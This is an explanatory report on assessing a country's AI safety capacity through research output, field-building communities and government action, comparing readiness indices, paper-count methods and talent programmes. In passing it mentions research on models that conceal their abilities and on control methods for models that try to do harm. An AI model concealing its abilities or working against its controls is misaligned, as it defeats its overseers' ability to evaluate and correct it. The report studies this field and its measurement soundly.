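# Assessing a country's capacity for AI safety: research, community and government action

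## What does it mean to assess a country's capacity for AI safety?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially the most advanced ones, through research, testing, rules and institutions. These harms include cyber, chemical and biological attacks that people carry out with AI, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Authors differ on which harms to include. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) considered all of these risks but built their assessment around the attacks only, because they judged that nobody had yet defined loss of control well enough to assess a country against it.

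A country's capacity for AI safety consists of the people, organisations, money, powers and skills it can use for this work. Capacity differs from what a government has announced, since a minister can promise a testing institute before anyone has been hired to work there. It also differs from results, which depend partly on luck and on decisions in the few countries where companies build the most advanced models.

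The evidence falls into three strands. Research is technical and policy work on how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent this. The organised community consists of the groups, networks, courses and non-profits that recruit, train and connect people working on AI safety. Government action covers laws, budgets and public bodies. These include state-backed bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, that test advanced AI, research its risks or advise on them. A country can be strong in one strand and have almost nothing in the other two.

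### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

Within each strand it matters a good deal what kind of thing an assessor counts. Inputs are the resources that go in, and activities are what people do with them. Outputs are the countable products. Outcomes are the changes in the world for the sake of which anyone paid for the rest. Some invented examples:

| | Research | Organised community | Government action |
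|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Salaries for ten researchers | A grant that pays a course organiser | A budget for an AI safety institute |
| Activity | Experiments on whether a model conceals its abilities | Teaching the course | Testing a model before its release |
| Output | A paper and a new test method | Thirty graduates | A test report with recommendations |
| Outcome | A developer uses the method to find and repair a fault | Graduates fill safety posts that had stood empty | The developer delays or changes a risky release |

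Capacity consists mostly of the inputs in the top row. Outputs are evidence that somebody has used that capacity, and assessments tend to rely on them because they are far easier to count. The G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024) compares AI publications, citations and patents across the G20, the forum of large economies, but reports that few members have detailed strategies for measuring what they spend on AI research and development. Reliable figures for the portion spent on safety are therefore unlikely.

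Outcomes are even harder to assess. GovAI, a research organisation, runs full-time, three-month fellowships to ease a shortage of expertise in AI governance. A record 74 people took part in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That figure measures the programme's size, but whether the shortage eased depends on where the fellows went to work. A fellow who trains in one country and takes a job in another adds to the second country's capacity.

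### Who needs an assessment, and for which decision

Whether a country's capacity for AI safety counts as high or low depends on who wants to know. This would be true, for example, of a country where forty people have finished a course in AI safety, two university groups occasionally publish on the subject, and the government has no office for it.

A funder deciding where to start a new organisation might be attracted to a country with forty trained people and no employer in the field. The organisation could hire from that group, and a modest grant could go further there than in a city that already has five such organisations. To estimate what one more grant would add, the funder needs to know how many trained people lack a post, whether a non-profit with foreign money can legally register and hire, and whether anyone local could lead it. A national total does not show this, because a low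 total may reflect either a neglected opportunity or a lack of people to employ.

The country's own government mainly needs a list of what is missing relative to the country's needs, and comparison with its neighbours is secondary. The G20 toolkit's format suits this purpose, though it covers the ethical development and use of AI in general. Officials answer a questionnaire adapted from one by UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, and analysts add statistics from international bodies such as the World Bank. The results fall under six headings, from national strategy to the labour market. The G20 Digital Economy Working Group treats readiness as a "dynamic status", meaning where a country stands at a given moment. Self-assessment works when officials face no penalty for an unfavourable answer. A public ranking based on the answers gives them a reason to overstate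 their country's readiness.

An international network of state testing bodies would not choose the country as a partner, because the network needs a counterpart with a legal mandate, staff who can run tests, and a way to protect confidential material. A country either meets each of these requirements or does not, and having forty course graduates does not make up for missing one.

### Indicators, indices, stages and profiles

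An indicator is one observable fact or number that an assessor uses as evidence of capacity, such as the number of staff at a country's AI safety institute. Nobody can observe capacity directly, so an indicator's usefulness depends on how closely it correlates with capacity.

A composite index combines several indicators into a single score by putting them on a common scale, weighting them and averaging them. It allows countries to be ranked, and it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another.

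A staged maturity framework is a set of ordered stages, each with written conditions. An assessor places a country or organisation in one of these stages. Some conditions may be gates, meaning that strength elsewhere cannot make up for failing to meet them.

In a profile, the assessor reports a result for each strand without averaging the results. Readers can see where a country is strong and weak, but they don't get an overall ranking of countries.

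The weights in a composite index deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes the structure of nine AI indexes, including the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Oxford Insights averaged indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars and pillars into a final score, with equal weights at every step. Indicators still counted unequally in the final score because some dimensions contained more of them than others. The "Vision" dimension had only one indicator, whether the country has a national AI strategy, while cybersecurity was one of five indicators in its dimension. The strategy therefore counted for one twelfth of the final score and cybersecurity for one sixtieth, so a government could raise its score five times as much by publishing a strategy as by earning a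 perfect mark on cybersecurity. Oxford Insights probably did not intend that ratio.

A framework can use the word "maturity" without having stages. The "AI maturity" component of the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* consists of scored survey answers on how well prepared central governments are to use AI. Boston Consulting Group's 2026 AI Maturity Matrix sorts more than 75 economies into six groups. According to Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China*, the groups reflect combinations of readiness and exposure to AI. They are types of economy, so a country does not have to pass through one to reach another.

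### Why AI readiness rankings answer a different question

General AI readiness rankings are easy to find and cover far more countries than any assessment specific to safety. The Government AI Readiness Index 2025, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) wrote for Oxford Insights, covers 195 countries. It addresses the question "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Earlier editions addressed the narrower question of how ready a government was to use AI in public services.

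The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars. Policy Capacity covers national AI policy, the resources behind it and international cooperation. AI Infrastructure covers computing power and data. Governance covers principles and rules that protect people's rights and society's interests, and Public Sector Adoption covers the state's own use of AI. Development and Diffusion covers the AI industry, skilled workers and the spread of the technology through the economy. Resilience covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of widespread AI. Safety is only one part of this last pillar, which includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security.

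The Resilience pillar appears to carry 10 per cent of the overall score, and AI safety is only part of that pillar. These weights are inferred from the published scores: 25 per cent each for AI Infrastructure and for Development and Diffusion, 15 per cent each for Governance and for Public Sector Adoption, and 10 per cent each for Policy Capacity and for Resilience. They reproduce the overall scores of the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Chile, India and Fiji to within a hundredth of a point. Counting all of Resilience and Governance as AI safety would bring its share to a quarter, and the other pillars concern building and using AI.

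The United Arab Emirates and Kenya make a useful pair:

| Pillar | Implied weight | United Arab Emirates (19th) | Kenya (68th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 73.00 | 69.00 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 73.77 | 39.17 |
| Governance | 15% | 72.50 | 70.63 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 97.27 | 62.14 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 57.34 | 35.48 |
| Resilience | 10% | 43.15 | 70.74 |

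Kenya ranks 18th in the world on Resilience, the one pillar that deals with safety, while the Emirates score below the global average of about 48. Yet the Emirates rank 49 places above Kenya overall, and infrastructure alone accounts for half of the gap in total score. With the implied weights, a Resilience score of zero would have moved the Emirates only from 19th to 28th. A funder or network that picked partners from the top of this table would be choosing largely on computing power and digital services.

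The Resilience column is not an adequate substitute for the overall ranking, though, because the pillar concerns what governments monitor and manage. Kenya also scores above Canada in that column (Canada has 67.57), but the scores don't measure how many AI safety researchers either country has. The index counts AI research under Development and Diffusion, which focuses on the spread of the technology, and none of the six pillar descriptions includes an organised AI safety community.

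The ranks are also less reliable than they look. Oxford Insights first released the 2025 edition in December with incorrect scores, which the press reported. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported the Philippines as 49th and China as sixth, but in the corrected version of January 2026 they are 43rd and eighth. Comparisons over time are doubtful too. China rose from 23rd to eighth and Spain from 31st to 13th between two editions with different questions and pillars, so the change of method may explain part of their rise. Iida and colleagues think that China's position understates its strength, because outsiders can see little of what its government does. Anyone who tries to assess safety work there will have the same difficulty.

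Other general rankings are no better at measuring capacity for AI safety. The six readiness dimensions in Boston Consulting Group's matrix are ambition, skills, policy and regulation, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem; none of them is AI safety. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, according to Puerta Pereira, includes tariff rates and the reliability of the postal service. These are sensible measures of whether an economy can absorb AI. Two assessments, the Global Index for AI Safety and one by the World Internet Conference, do address safety directly and need separate discussion.

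### Working on AI safety and withstanding harm from AI

People who ask how prepared a country is may also want to know how badly it would suffer if something went wrong.

Gandhi and colleagues define risk in the usual way, as the likelihood and severity of a harmful event, and argue that both depend on conditions outside the AI model. The same model that can help an attacker write malicious code is less dangerous where organisations install security updates promptly than where hospitals run on old software. Testing a model before release therefore only partly predicts its risk. Gandhi and colleagues also take up an earlier argument by Bernardi and others that as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to deploy powerful systems without safeguards, and restrictions on the models will protect society less.

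The framework sorts a country's conditions under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health. Coping capacity is what a country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency response plans and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training cybersecurity staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers do not ship material that could be used to make a pathogen. The assessor chooses measurable indicators under each heading for each risk.

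The authors tried this on Australia with public data and produced a profile with no overall score. They found specific gaps, including weak stockpiling for health emergencies and too few government entities meeting core cybersecurity requirements. But they could not say whether Australia was doing well, because they had no agreed standard of sufficient resilience and no comparable results for other countries. This problem recurs throughout the subject. Many of their sources were also index rankings, which only place a country relative to others. They call the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment, which seems right given that it covers two types of risk and has been tried on one country.

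A country can be resilient in this sense without having the capacity to work on AI safety, and the reverse is also possible. A country with excellent hospitals, careful network administrators and no AI safety researchers would withstand a good deal but contribute little to making AI systems safer. A research group that finds a way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model helps every country where people use that model, while a stockpile of medicines mostly protects the population that paid for it. The funder and the network in the earlier example care about the capacity to work on AI safety, but a health ministry may care more about resilience.

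The two overlap in government action, because adaptive capacity includes public policy. A law that requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders makes a society more resilient, and it is also AI safety work if the legislature passed it because AI lowers the skill needed to build a pathogen. Assessors of AI safety capacity can reasonably use purpose as the criterion, counting the laws, offices and budgets that a state directs at risks from AI and leaving hospital beds and broadband to resilience assessments.

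## How can AI safety research in a country be measured?

Most attempts to measure a country's AI safety research count published papers, because papers are public and usually list where their authors work. A country's ranking can depend on which database the assessor chooses, which papers they classify as AI safety, how they assign papers to countries, and how they count a paper whose authors work in several countries.

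### Choosing a database

The broadest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its database holds more than 280 million scholarly articles, merged from five sources, including OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, with duplicates removed. It includes papers in obscure engineering journals that a narrower search would miss. However, it lacks many articles published only in Chinese, its coverage of the latest years is incomplete, and 28 per cent of the organisations in it have no country listed.

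The alternative is to search a few leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers that three top machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. These conferences reject most submissions, so the papers are more even in quality, but a small country may have only a handful of them. The choice of conferences also favours some kinds of research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) drew on 69,290 papers from ten venues, of which 76.5 per cent came from machine learning venues and only 2.5 per cent from conferences on ethics and society. A country whose researchers mostly write about AI policy would have very few papers in a count from those venues.

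### Deciding which papers are about AI safety

The easiest method is to search titles and abstracts for keywords, but many of the obvious keywords also appear in papers unrelated to safety. In a first pass over papers on generative AI, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) labelled a paper as safety and reliability research if it contained any of 23 terms, including "control", "testing" and "evaluation", though nearly every machine learning paper includes some kind of evaluation. A shorter list lets in fewer irrelevant papers but misses safety papers that use different vocabulary, which is common in a young field.

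*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) first filtered papers using hand-compiled lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to judge each paper that matched at least one term. This left 6,442 papers. It scored each of these by dividing the number of safety matches by the total number of matches, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75 and counted as mixed. This kind of score is useful because a good deal of work, for example on biased medical software, belongs to both fields.

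*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) recommends identifying AI research as a whole by the subject categories in databases such as OpenAlex rather than by keywords. ETO points out that the leading research repositories have no such category for AI safety, so its staff wrote their own definition. It covers research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias (in a credit-scoring model, for example), monitoring and alignment with human values. The definition excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and usually excludes public policy research, so a proposal for licensing advanced AI developers probably would not count.

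To apply this definition to a whole database, ETO trained a classifier, a statistical model that sorts articles into categories. Staff read and labelled 2,806 titles and abstracts. They then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly keyword matches, to roughly label thousands more articles, and trained the model on those rough labels. Compared with the human labels, the model's output had a precision of 73.1 per cent, meaning that about 27 of every 100 articles it marked as safety research were something else. Its recall was 79.8 per cent, meaning that it missed about 20 of every 100 safety research articles.

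These errors partly cancel in a total. The corrected number of articles is the number marked, multiplied by precision and divided by recall:

corrected count = marked count × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 0.92 × marked count

The true correction is probably larger. Staff chose many of the test articles because they looked relevant to safety, and a classifier produces more false positives in a collection where safety papers are rarer. The human labels were also uncertain. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed only 75 per cent of the time. Errors would distort a comparison of countries if they were more common for some countries than for others, and these figures do not show whether they are.

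A language model can now do all of the classification. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used one to sort every paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. Its definition of AI safety is narrower than ETO's because it puts explainability, truthfulness and fairness in separate classes. It still found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total, and the share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent at the two conferences held so far in 2026. The instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper are public, so anyone who disagrees with the definition can change it and recount.

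### Assigning papers to countries

According to the *Documentation* for ETO's Research Almanac, the website where ETO publishes these counts, an article belongs to a country if at least one author lists an organisation there, whatever the author's nationality. An article by one author in Texas and one in Tokyo counts as a full article for both the United States and Japan, and adding a second author from Texas would not change either count.

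Whole counting adds one to a country's total for each article with at least one author working there. Fractional counting divides each article among countries according to the share of its authors who work in each. For an article with three authors in China and one in Singapore, whole counting gives each country 1, while fractional counting gives China 0.75 and Singapore 0.25. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* used fractional shares to compare institutions.

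Whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in. Fractional counting comes closer to how much of the work its researchers did, and so to capacity, although it assumes that every author contributed equally. The two counts differ most for small countries with many foreign collaborators. Singapore's researchers, for example, have written more than 10,000 AI articles with colleagues in China since 2010, according to ETO's *Singapore's AI research collaboration with China more than doubled*. Arnold and Melot, in *Documentation*, describe an open file, updated monthly, of ETO's subject labels for the works in OpenAlex, which lets assessors try both methods without first building a classifier.

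### What the Emerging Technology Observatory found

ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering six years. The first appeared in April 2024 with *The state of global AI safety research*, and the second in 2025 with *Still a drop in the bucket*. The newest, from 2026, extends the data through 2024, according to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. An article is highly cited if it is among the most-cited 10 per cent of AI safety articles from its year.

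| Years covered | All AI safety articles: US / China / Europe | Highly cited articles: US / China / Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% / 12% / 19% | 58% / 20% / 15% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% / 12% / 18% | 44% / 18% / 17% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% / 12% / no total | 30% / 16% / no total |

The newest figures, on ETO's *AI safety* page, show the United States with 1,643 highly cited articles and China with 916, followed by the United Kingdom with 313 and Germany with 264. The page lists European countries separately, and adding their totals would count an article with authors in both France and Germany twice, so 17 per cent remains the latest figure for Europe.

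The rows of the table can be used individually but not as a trend, and American research is not in the steep decline they seem to show. The United States had 30 per cent of the roughly 45,000 articles in the 2018–2023 data, or about 13,500, but only 11,829 in the newest release. Yet that release also shows American output growing by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. At least part of the fall must come from changes in the data, and ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two. ETO corrected millions of author affiliations, which lowered some countries' counts, and it dropped a commercial database that had supplied about 7 per cent of its publications. The affiliation corrections are the likelier cause, because ETO found that the loss of the database was roughly even across regions and fields.

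Safety is still a small part of AI research. ETO put it at about 2 per cent in both of its written reports. Its newest release counts some 56,000 safety articles, which is about 3 per cent of the roughly 1.85 million AI articles in ETO's general figures. The share is 4.5 per cent in the United States (11,829 of 261,681) and 1.5 per cent in China (6,772 of 459,932). China publishes far more on AI, but a smaller share of it is on safety, at least under this definition.

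All of these figures leave out articles without an English title or abstract. This affects Chinese authors most, because Chinese is the second most common language of academic publishing and ETO has trouble obtaining Chinese data. China's total is therefore too low. Safety's 1.5 per cent share of China's AI articles could be too high or too low, because the missing articles include some on AI in general as well as some on safety.

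### China, the United States and Singapore under three measures

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a group led by Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, puts China first, with 9,521 AI safety papers as of February 2025, compared with 9,319 from the United States and 745 from Singapore. The group searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, using keywords from the *International AI Safety Report*, and used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to help decide which papers were relevant.

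These counts can be expressed relative to each country's AI research or to its population. With populations of about 1.41 billion, 340 million and 6 million, the results are:

| Measure | China | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers | 9,521 (first) | 9,319 (second) | 745 (third) |
| Share of the country's AI papers | below 7.7% | below 7.7% | 9.1% (first) |
| AI safety papers per million inhabitants | about 7 (third) | about 27 (second) | about 124 (first) |

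The index gives exact shares only for its top three countries, which are Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates are third with 7.7 per cent, so China and the United States must be lower, but their order is unknown. (ETO's figures, which use a different definition, would put the United States well ahead of China.)

The ranking by total and the ranking per inhabitant are exact opposites, and both are correct. The total shows where most findings come from. The share shows how much attention a country's AI researchers pay to safety. The figure per inhabitant largely reflects how research-intensive a country is. Singapore, for example, is also among the leaders in AI papers of all kinds per million inhabitants, according to IFF (2025), a report from the International Finance Forum. Shares can mislead because a country can rank high with few safety papers. Saudi Arabia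 has the second-highest share in the world with only 217.

China's lead in the total is 202 papers, or about 2 per cent, which is much smaller than the error rates of ETO's classifier. In ETO's own count, the United States leads by 75 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that ETO excludes most research on privacy, while privacy and data security is among the largest topics in the index. If a stricter definition removed 20 per cent of the Chinese papers and 15 per cent of the American ones, the United States would lead by 7,921 papers to 7,617. The index does not show whether Chinese researchers publish relatively more on privacy, because it gives topics only for all 40 countries together. The databases and periods also differ, so the definition may explain only part of the difference between the two counts.

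### Counting researchers

Counting people avoids some of these problems, since capacity consists more of people than of papers. The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, gives a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide, up from about 400 in the same analyst's 2022 estimate. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.) About 600 are in technical research and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy.

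The analyst used an AI search tool to find organisations that work on AI safety, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. He listed 70 technical organisations, two of which had closed, and 45 others. Many of the entries are guesses. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. One Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, but a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work counted as AI safety.

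Omissions are probably the larger problem, because the list consists mainly of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and most people who write safety papers work elsewhere. Among the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available for *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. Some of the other papers' authors may have written only one paper on the subject, but some work on it full time in ordinary computer science departments.

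This affects countries unequally. The recognisably Chinese organisations on the list account for 45 full-time equivalents, or 4 per cent of the total, while China has 12 per cent of the articles in ETO's count and 29 per cent in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. The list also leaves out Singapore's AI safety institute and its host, Nanyang Technological University, which is among the ten organisations in the world with the most highly cited AI safety articles. A funder who relied on the headcount could easily conclude that Singapore has no AI safety researchers.

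Dividing the 1,100 among countries is even harder, because the list gives one figure per organisation and no locations. Google DeepMind, with 30 technical safety staff on the list, has its headquarters in London, an American owner and researchers in several countries. The *Global Index for AI Safety* treats it as British. Some smaller groups hire remotely and have no obvious home country. It is sensible to count people where they live and work, but this means asking each organisation for its staff numbers by country. That is manageable in a small country, where there may be only a dozen people to find, but losing just two of ten researchers would cut such a country's capacity by a fifth.

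### Money and movement

Funding figures would show what a government or foundation is willing to pay for, but the G20 toolkit found few countries ready to measure even their general AI research spending. A national total can count either the money that funders in a country give or the money that researchers there spend, and the two can differ widely. If a foundation in California pays a researcher in Nairobi, the money adds to the American total on the first measure and the Kenyan total on the second. The second is the right measure of capacity, preferably in researcher-years because salaries vary so much.

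Acknowledgements in papers give partial evidence of who funds safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, while 10 acknowledged the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most common philanthropic funder. A country's research may therefore depend on one foreign donor. However, acknowledgements do not show how much each funder gave, and the search covered only funders already known to support AI safety, so it could have missed a national science agency.

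Emigration also makes paper counts misleading. ETO credits each article to the organisation that its author named at the time, so a researcher who published ten articles in Toronto and moved to San Francisco in 2023 still adds ten to Canada's total for 2019–2024. That total fairly records where the work was done, but it includes work by people whom a Canadian institute can no longer hire. An assessor can correct for this by counting people who have published on AI safety in the past two years and whose latest paper gives an address in the country. Comparing researchers' earlier and later addresses also shows how many arrived and how many left.

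### Company research and the testing of frontier models

Much safety research takes place inside companies and never becomes a paper. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, commenting on ETO's first figures, noted that technology companies would describe safety as part of their ordinary work. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most AI safety articles includes Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which build some of the world's most advanced models. Yet Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount, more than almost any other organisation. Paper counts therefore understate safety research in the countries where these companies employ their safety staff, above all the United States.

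The companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced available, control what outsiders can study. Industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent. To test a frontier model before its release, researchers need an agreement with the developer, secure computers, engineers who can build the tests, and specialists in subjects such as cyber attacks or biology. A university group can publish for years on the robustness of small open models without any of these.

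Published safety research is spread unevenly across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 55 evaluate dangerous capabilities, and nine are about control, which means methods for keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to. According to the paper, the true shares may be higher because much safety work appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts.

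Countries with similar numbers of AI safety papers can differ widely in their governments' capacity to test AI models, as Germany and the United Kingdom show. ETO counts slightly more AI safety articles for Germany (2,588) than for the United Kingdom (2,471). But in February 2025, the *Global Index for AI Safety* listed two national AI safety institutions for the United Kingdom and none for Germany. The headcount lists 50 technical staff at the larger British institution, the AI Security Institute, and classifies them under evaluations.

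### A short set of indicators

An assessor with limited time could report the following six figures side by side. All six should use one written definition of AI safety, applied the same way to every country.

| Indicator | Known bias |
|---|---|
| AI safety papers from the past three years, counted fractionally | Misses company research and much work in languages other than English; sensitive to the definition |
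| AI safety papers as a share of the country's AI papers | Can look high where there is little AI research of any kind |
| Full-time equivalent safety researchers, by place of work | Misses academics outside self-described safety organisations; unstable in small countries |
| Money spent on safety research in the country, in researcher-years | Misses spending inside companies; few governments record it |
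| Safety researchers who arrived and left in the past two years | Misses people who do not publish; addresses in papers lag behind actual moves |
| Staff who have tested a frontier model before its release | Depends on developers granting access; confidentiality hides some of the work |

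## How can an organised AI safety community be measured?

A count of researchers covers the people working on AI safety in a country today, but whether more people join them depends a good deal on the organised community. Its courses and local groups leave fewer public records than research does, so most available figures come from the organisations themselves or their funders.

### From first contact to full-time work

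Practitioners call the work of such a community field-building. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, this work has no standard job description. One field-builder may write a curriculum and teach it online, while another matches newcomers with mentors or plans conferences.

Many people begin with an introductory course, such as BlueDot Impact's online courses, which take 25 to 40 hours. Others start in a local group, often one where a few student volunteers run a weekly discussion. National networks support these groups and deal with the country's universities and officials. Research fellowships let newcomers work under an experienced researcher for some months. Shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley, California, house several organisations and their visitors. Advocacy groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt development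 of the most powerful systems, recruit volunteers for public campaigns.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), follows nine people through these steps. One of them, Adam Kaufman, joined a reading group at Harvard and met the head of Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, at a retreat. He then did a fellowship at Redwood through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with senior researchers, and has worked there since. A student in a country with no AI safety fellowships or employers could join a reading group at home but would have to go abroad for the rest.

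### Indicators for each step

| Indicator | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Paid organisers | Full-time equivalents, with volunteers reported separately |
| Course completions | Residents who finish a first course, next to the number who started |
| People placed in jobs | Graduates in paid AI safety work 18 months later, minus those who already did such work when they enrolled |
| People who stay in the country | Of those placed three years ago, the share who still work on AI safety there |
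| Organisations surviving after three years | Of all those that started at least three years ago, the share still active |
| Domestic funding | The share of the community's money that comes from people and institutions in the country |

Organisations publish enrolments more readily than completions, and the two figures can differ widely. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer*, an invitation to local groups to join a shared course, gives a completion rate of 63 per cent for earlier rounds. At that rate, a country that counted everyone enrolled in the course as a graduate would overstate its graduates by more than half.

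To calculate a survival rate, an assessor needs a list of the organisations that existed at the start of the period. Suppose ten groups started in 2022 and six have since closed. A directory compiled today would list only the four survivors, and an assessor using it would calculate a survival rate of 100 per cent. A local group's survival can also depend on a central organisation's funding. A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked how PauseAI was telling its local chapters that its central funding would last only until October. The chapters mostly ran themselves, but they relied on the central staff for coordination.

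Domestic funding matters because a foreign donor cannot withdraw it. It also suggests that someone in the country besides the organisers values the work. University funding may take the form of teaching. *Announcing CeSIA*, which introduces the French Center for AI Safety, describes accredited courses at ENS Ulm, an elite university in Paris, and in a master's programme. A course that is part of a degree is probably harder to cancel than one that needs a new grant every year.

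### Two countries with equal membership

The number of members in a country's AI safety groups is a tempting measure because organisers usually know it. In this invented example, two countries each have 200 members:

| Stage | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Members of AI safety groups | 200 | 200 |
| Finished an introductory course | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
| Finished a research fellowship | 24 (20%) | 20 (33%) |
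| Found full-time AI safety work | 16 (67%) | 15 (75%) |
| Still doing it in the country three years later | 2 (12.5%) | 12 (80%) |

Each percentage is a share of the row above, and the last row is the membership multiplied by all four percentages. Country A is ahead in graduates, fellows and placements, but ends with two people compared with Country B's twelve, probably because Country A has no employers in the field.

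The two countries also need different improvements. If every member in Country A finished the course and nothing else changed, the final number would rise from two to about three. If half the people placed in jobs stayed, it would rise to eight. Country B already keeps most of its people, so better retention could add at most three, while matching Country A's course completion rate would double its final number to 24. A funder who saw only the membership figures would have no reason to treat the two countries differently.

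People who leave a country still add to the world's capacity for AI safety. Ryan Kidd, another of the nine people in Coefficient Giving's account, helped run a group at the University of Queensland during his physics doctorate. He came from Australia to Berkeley for a workshop in 2022 and now directs MATS. A funder who cares about AI safety worldwide would count this as a success for the Queensland group, but an Australian ministry looking for staff might not.

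Careers also don't always follow the steps of a funnel. Someone may take eight years to complete every step, and an experienced civil servant may move straight into AI policy without a course or a fellowship. An assessor should count people who enter from other professions separately, because including them would inflate the conversion rates.

### How much the programmes themselves achieve

A person who takes a course and later works on AI safety might have done so anyway. The summary of *2022 AI alignment course*, about an early BlueDot course, allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. The course accepted 342 people. The number of participants working on AI safety rose from 18 when it began to 123 by 2024, an increase of 105. BlueDot compared what people had planned in 2022 with what they said in 2024, and attributed only 20 of the 105 to the course. At £440 per student, the course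 cost about £1,400 for each additional person in the field, or about £7,500 for each one BlueDot attributed to the course. BlueDot believed it had helped the other 85 contribute sooner or more effectively, which is useful but does not enlarge the field in the same way.

BlueDot's current claims are harder to use. It has more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Applied to all its alumni, that rate would mean 2,500 people, more than twice the worldwide headcount of about 1,100. The headcount misses some people, but the gap is large enough that "impactful roles" probably also includes many jobs outside AI safety.

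*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes two surveys that provide the broadest evidence that such programmes change careers. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, what had influenced their careers. The 329 respondents in 2023 included staff of AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. For one question, respondents listed their four most important influences without a set of options to choose from, so an answer could be a partner or simple curiosity.

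Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent and effective altruism conferences at 12 per cent. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many early AI safety groups grew out of it. Eleven per cent named the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Only 2 per cent named MATS, but the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when it was new.

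The author acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves, and that people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. Nearly everyone in the sample had also already reached the field or come close. Eighty-two people named a university group, but nobody knows how many others attended such groups and chose other careers. The survey therefore can't be used to calculate what percentage of people move from one stage of a funnel to the next. The published table also has no figures by country, and a group in Sofia may not have the same effect as one at Harvard, the university of three of the nine people in the post.

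This survey probably favours grant-making to some extent, because the team behind it gave away over $150 million in 2025 and uses the survey to judge its own grants. The open question is a partial safeguard, since respondents had to think of the programmes themselves. The survey is fairly good evidence that these programmes played a part in many careers, but weak evidence about how many people would have done something else without them. It gives even less support to the post's main recommendation, that many new recruits at large safety organisations would do more good by starting capacity-building projects. The author acknowledges having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

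Outside evaluation of AI safety talent programmes is scarce. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found none that had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results. She counts a placement as growth in the field only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. None of the 17 had published anything about the second condition. She cites an estimate that some 2,000 to 2,500 people may finish research fellowships in 2026, while senior mentors and experienced managers are in short supply. If so, a country may have many junior graduates even though the field has a greater need for mentors and managers.

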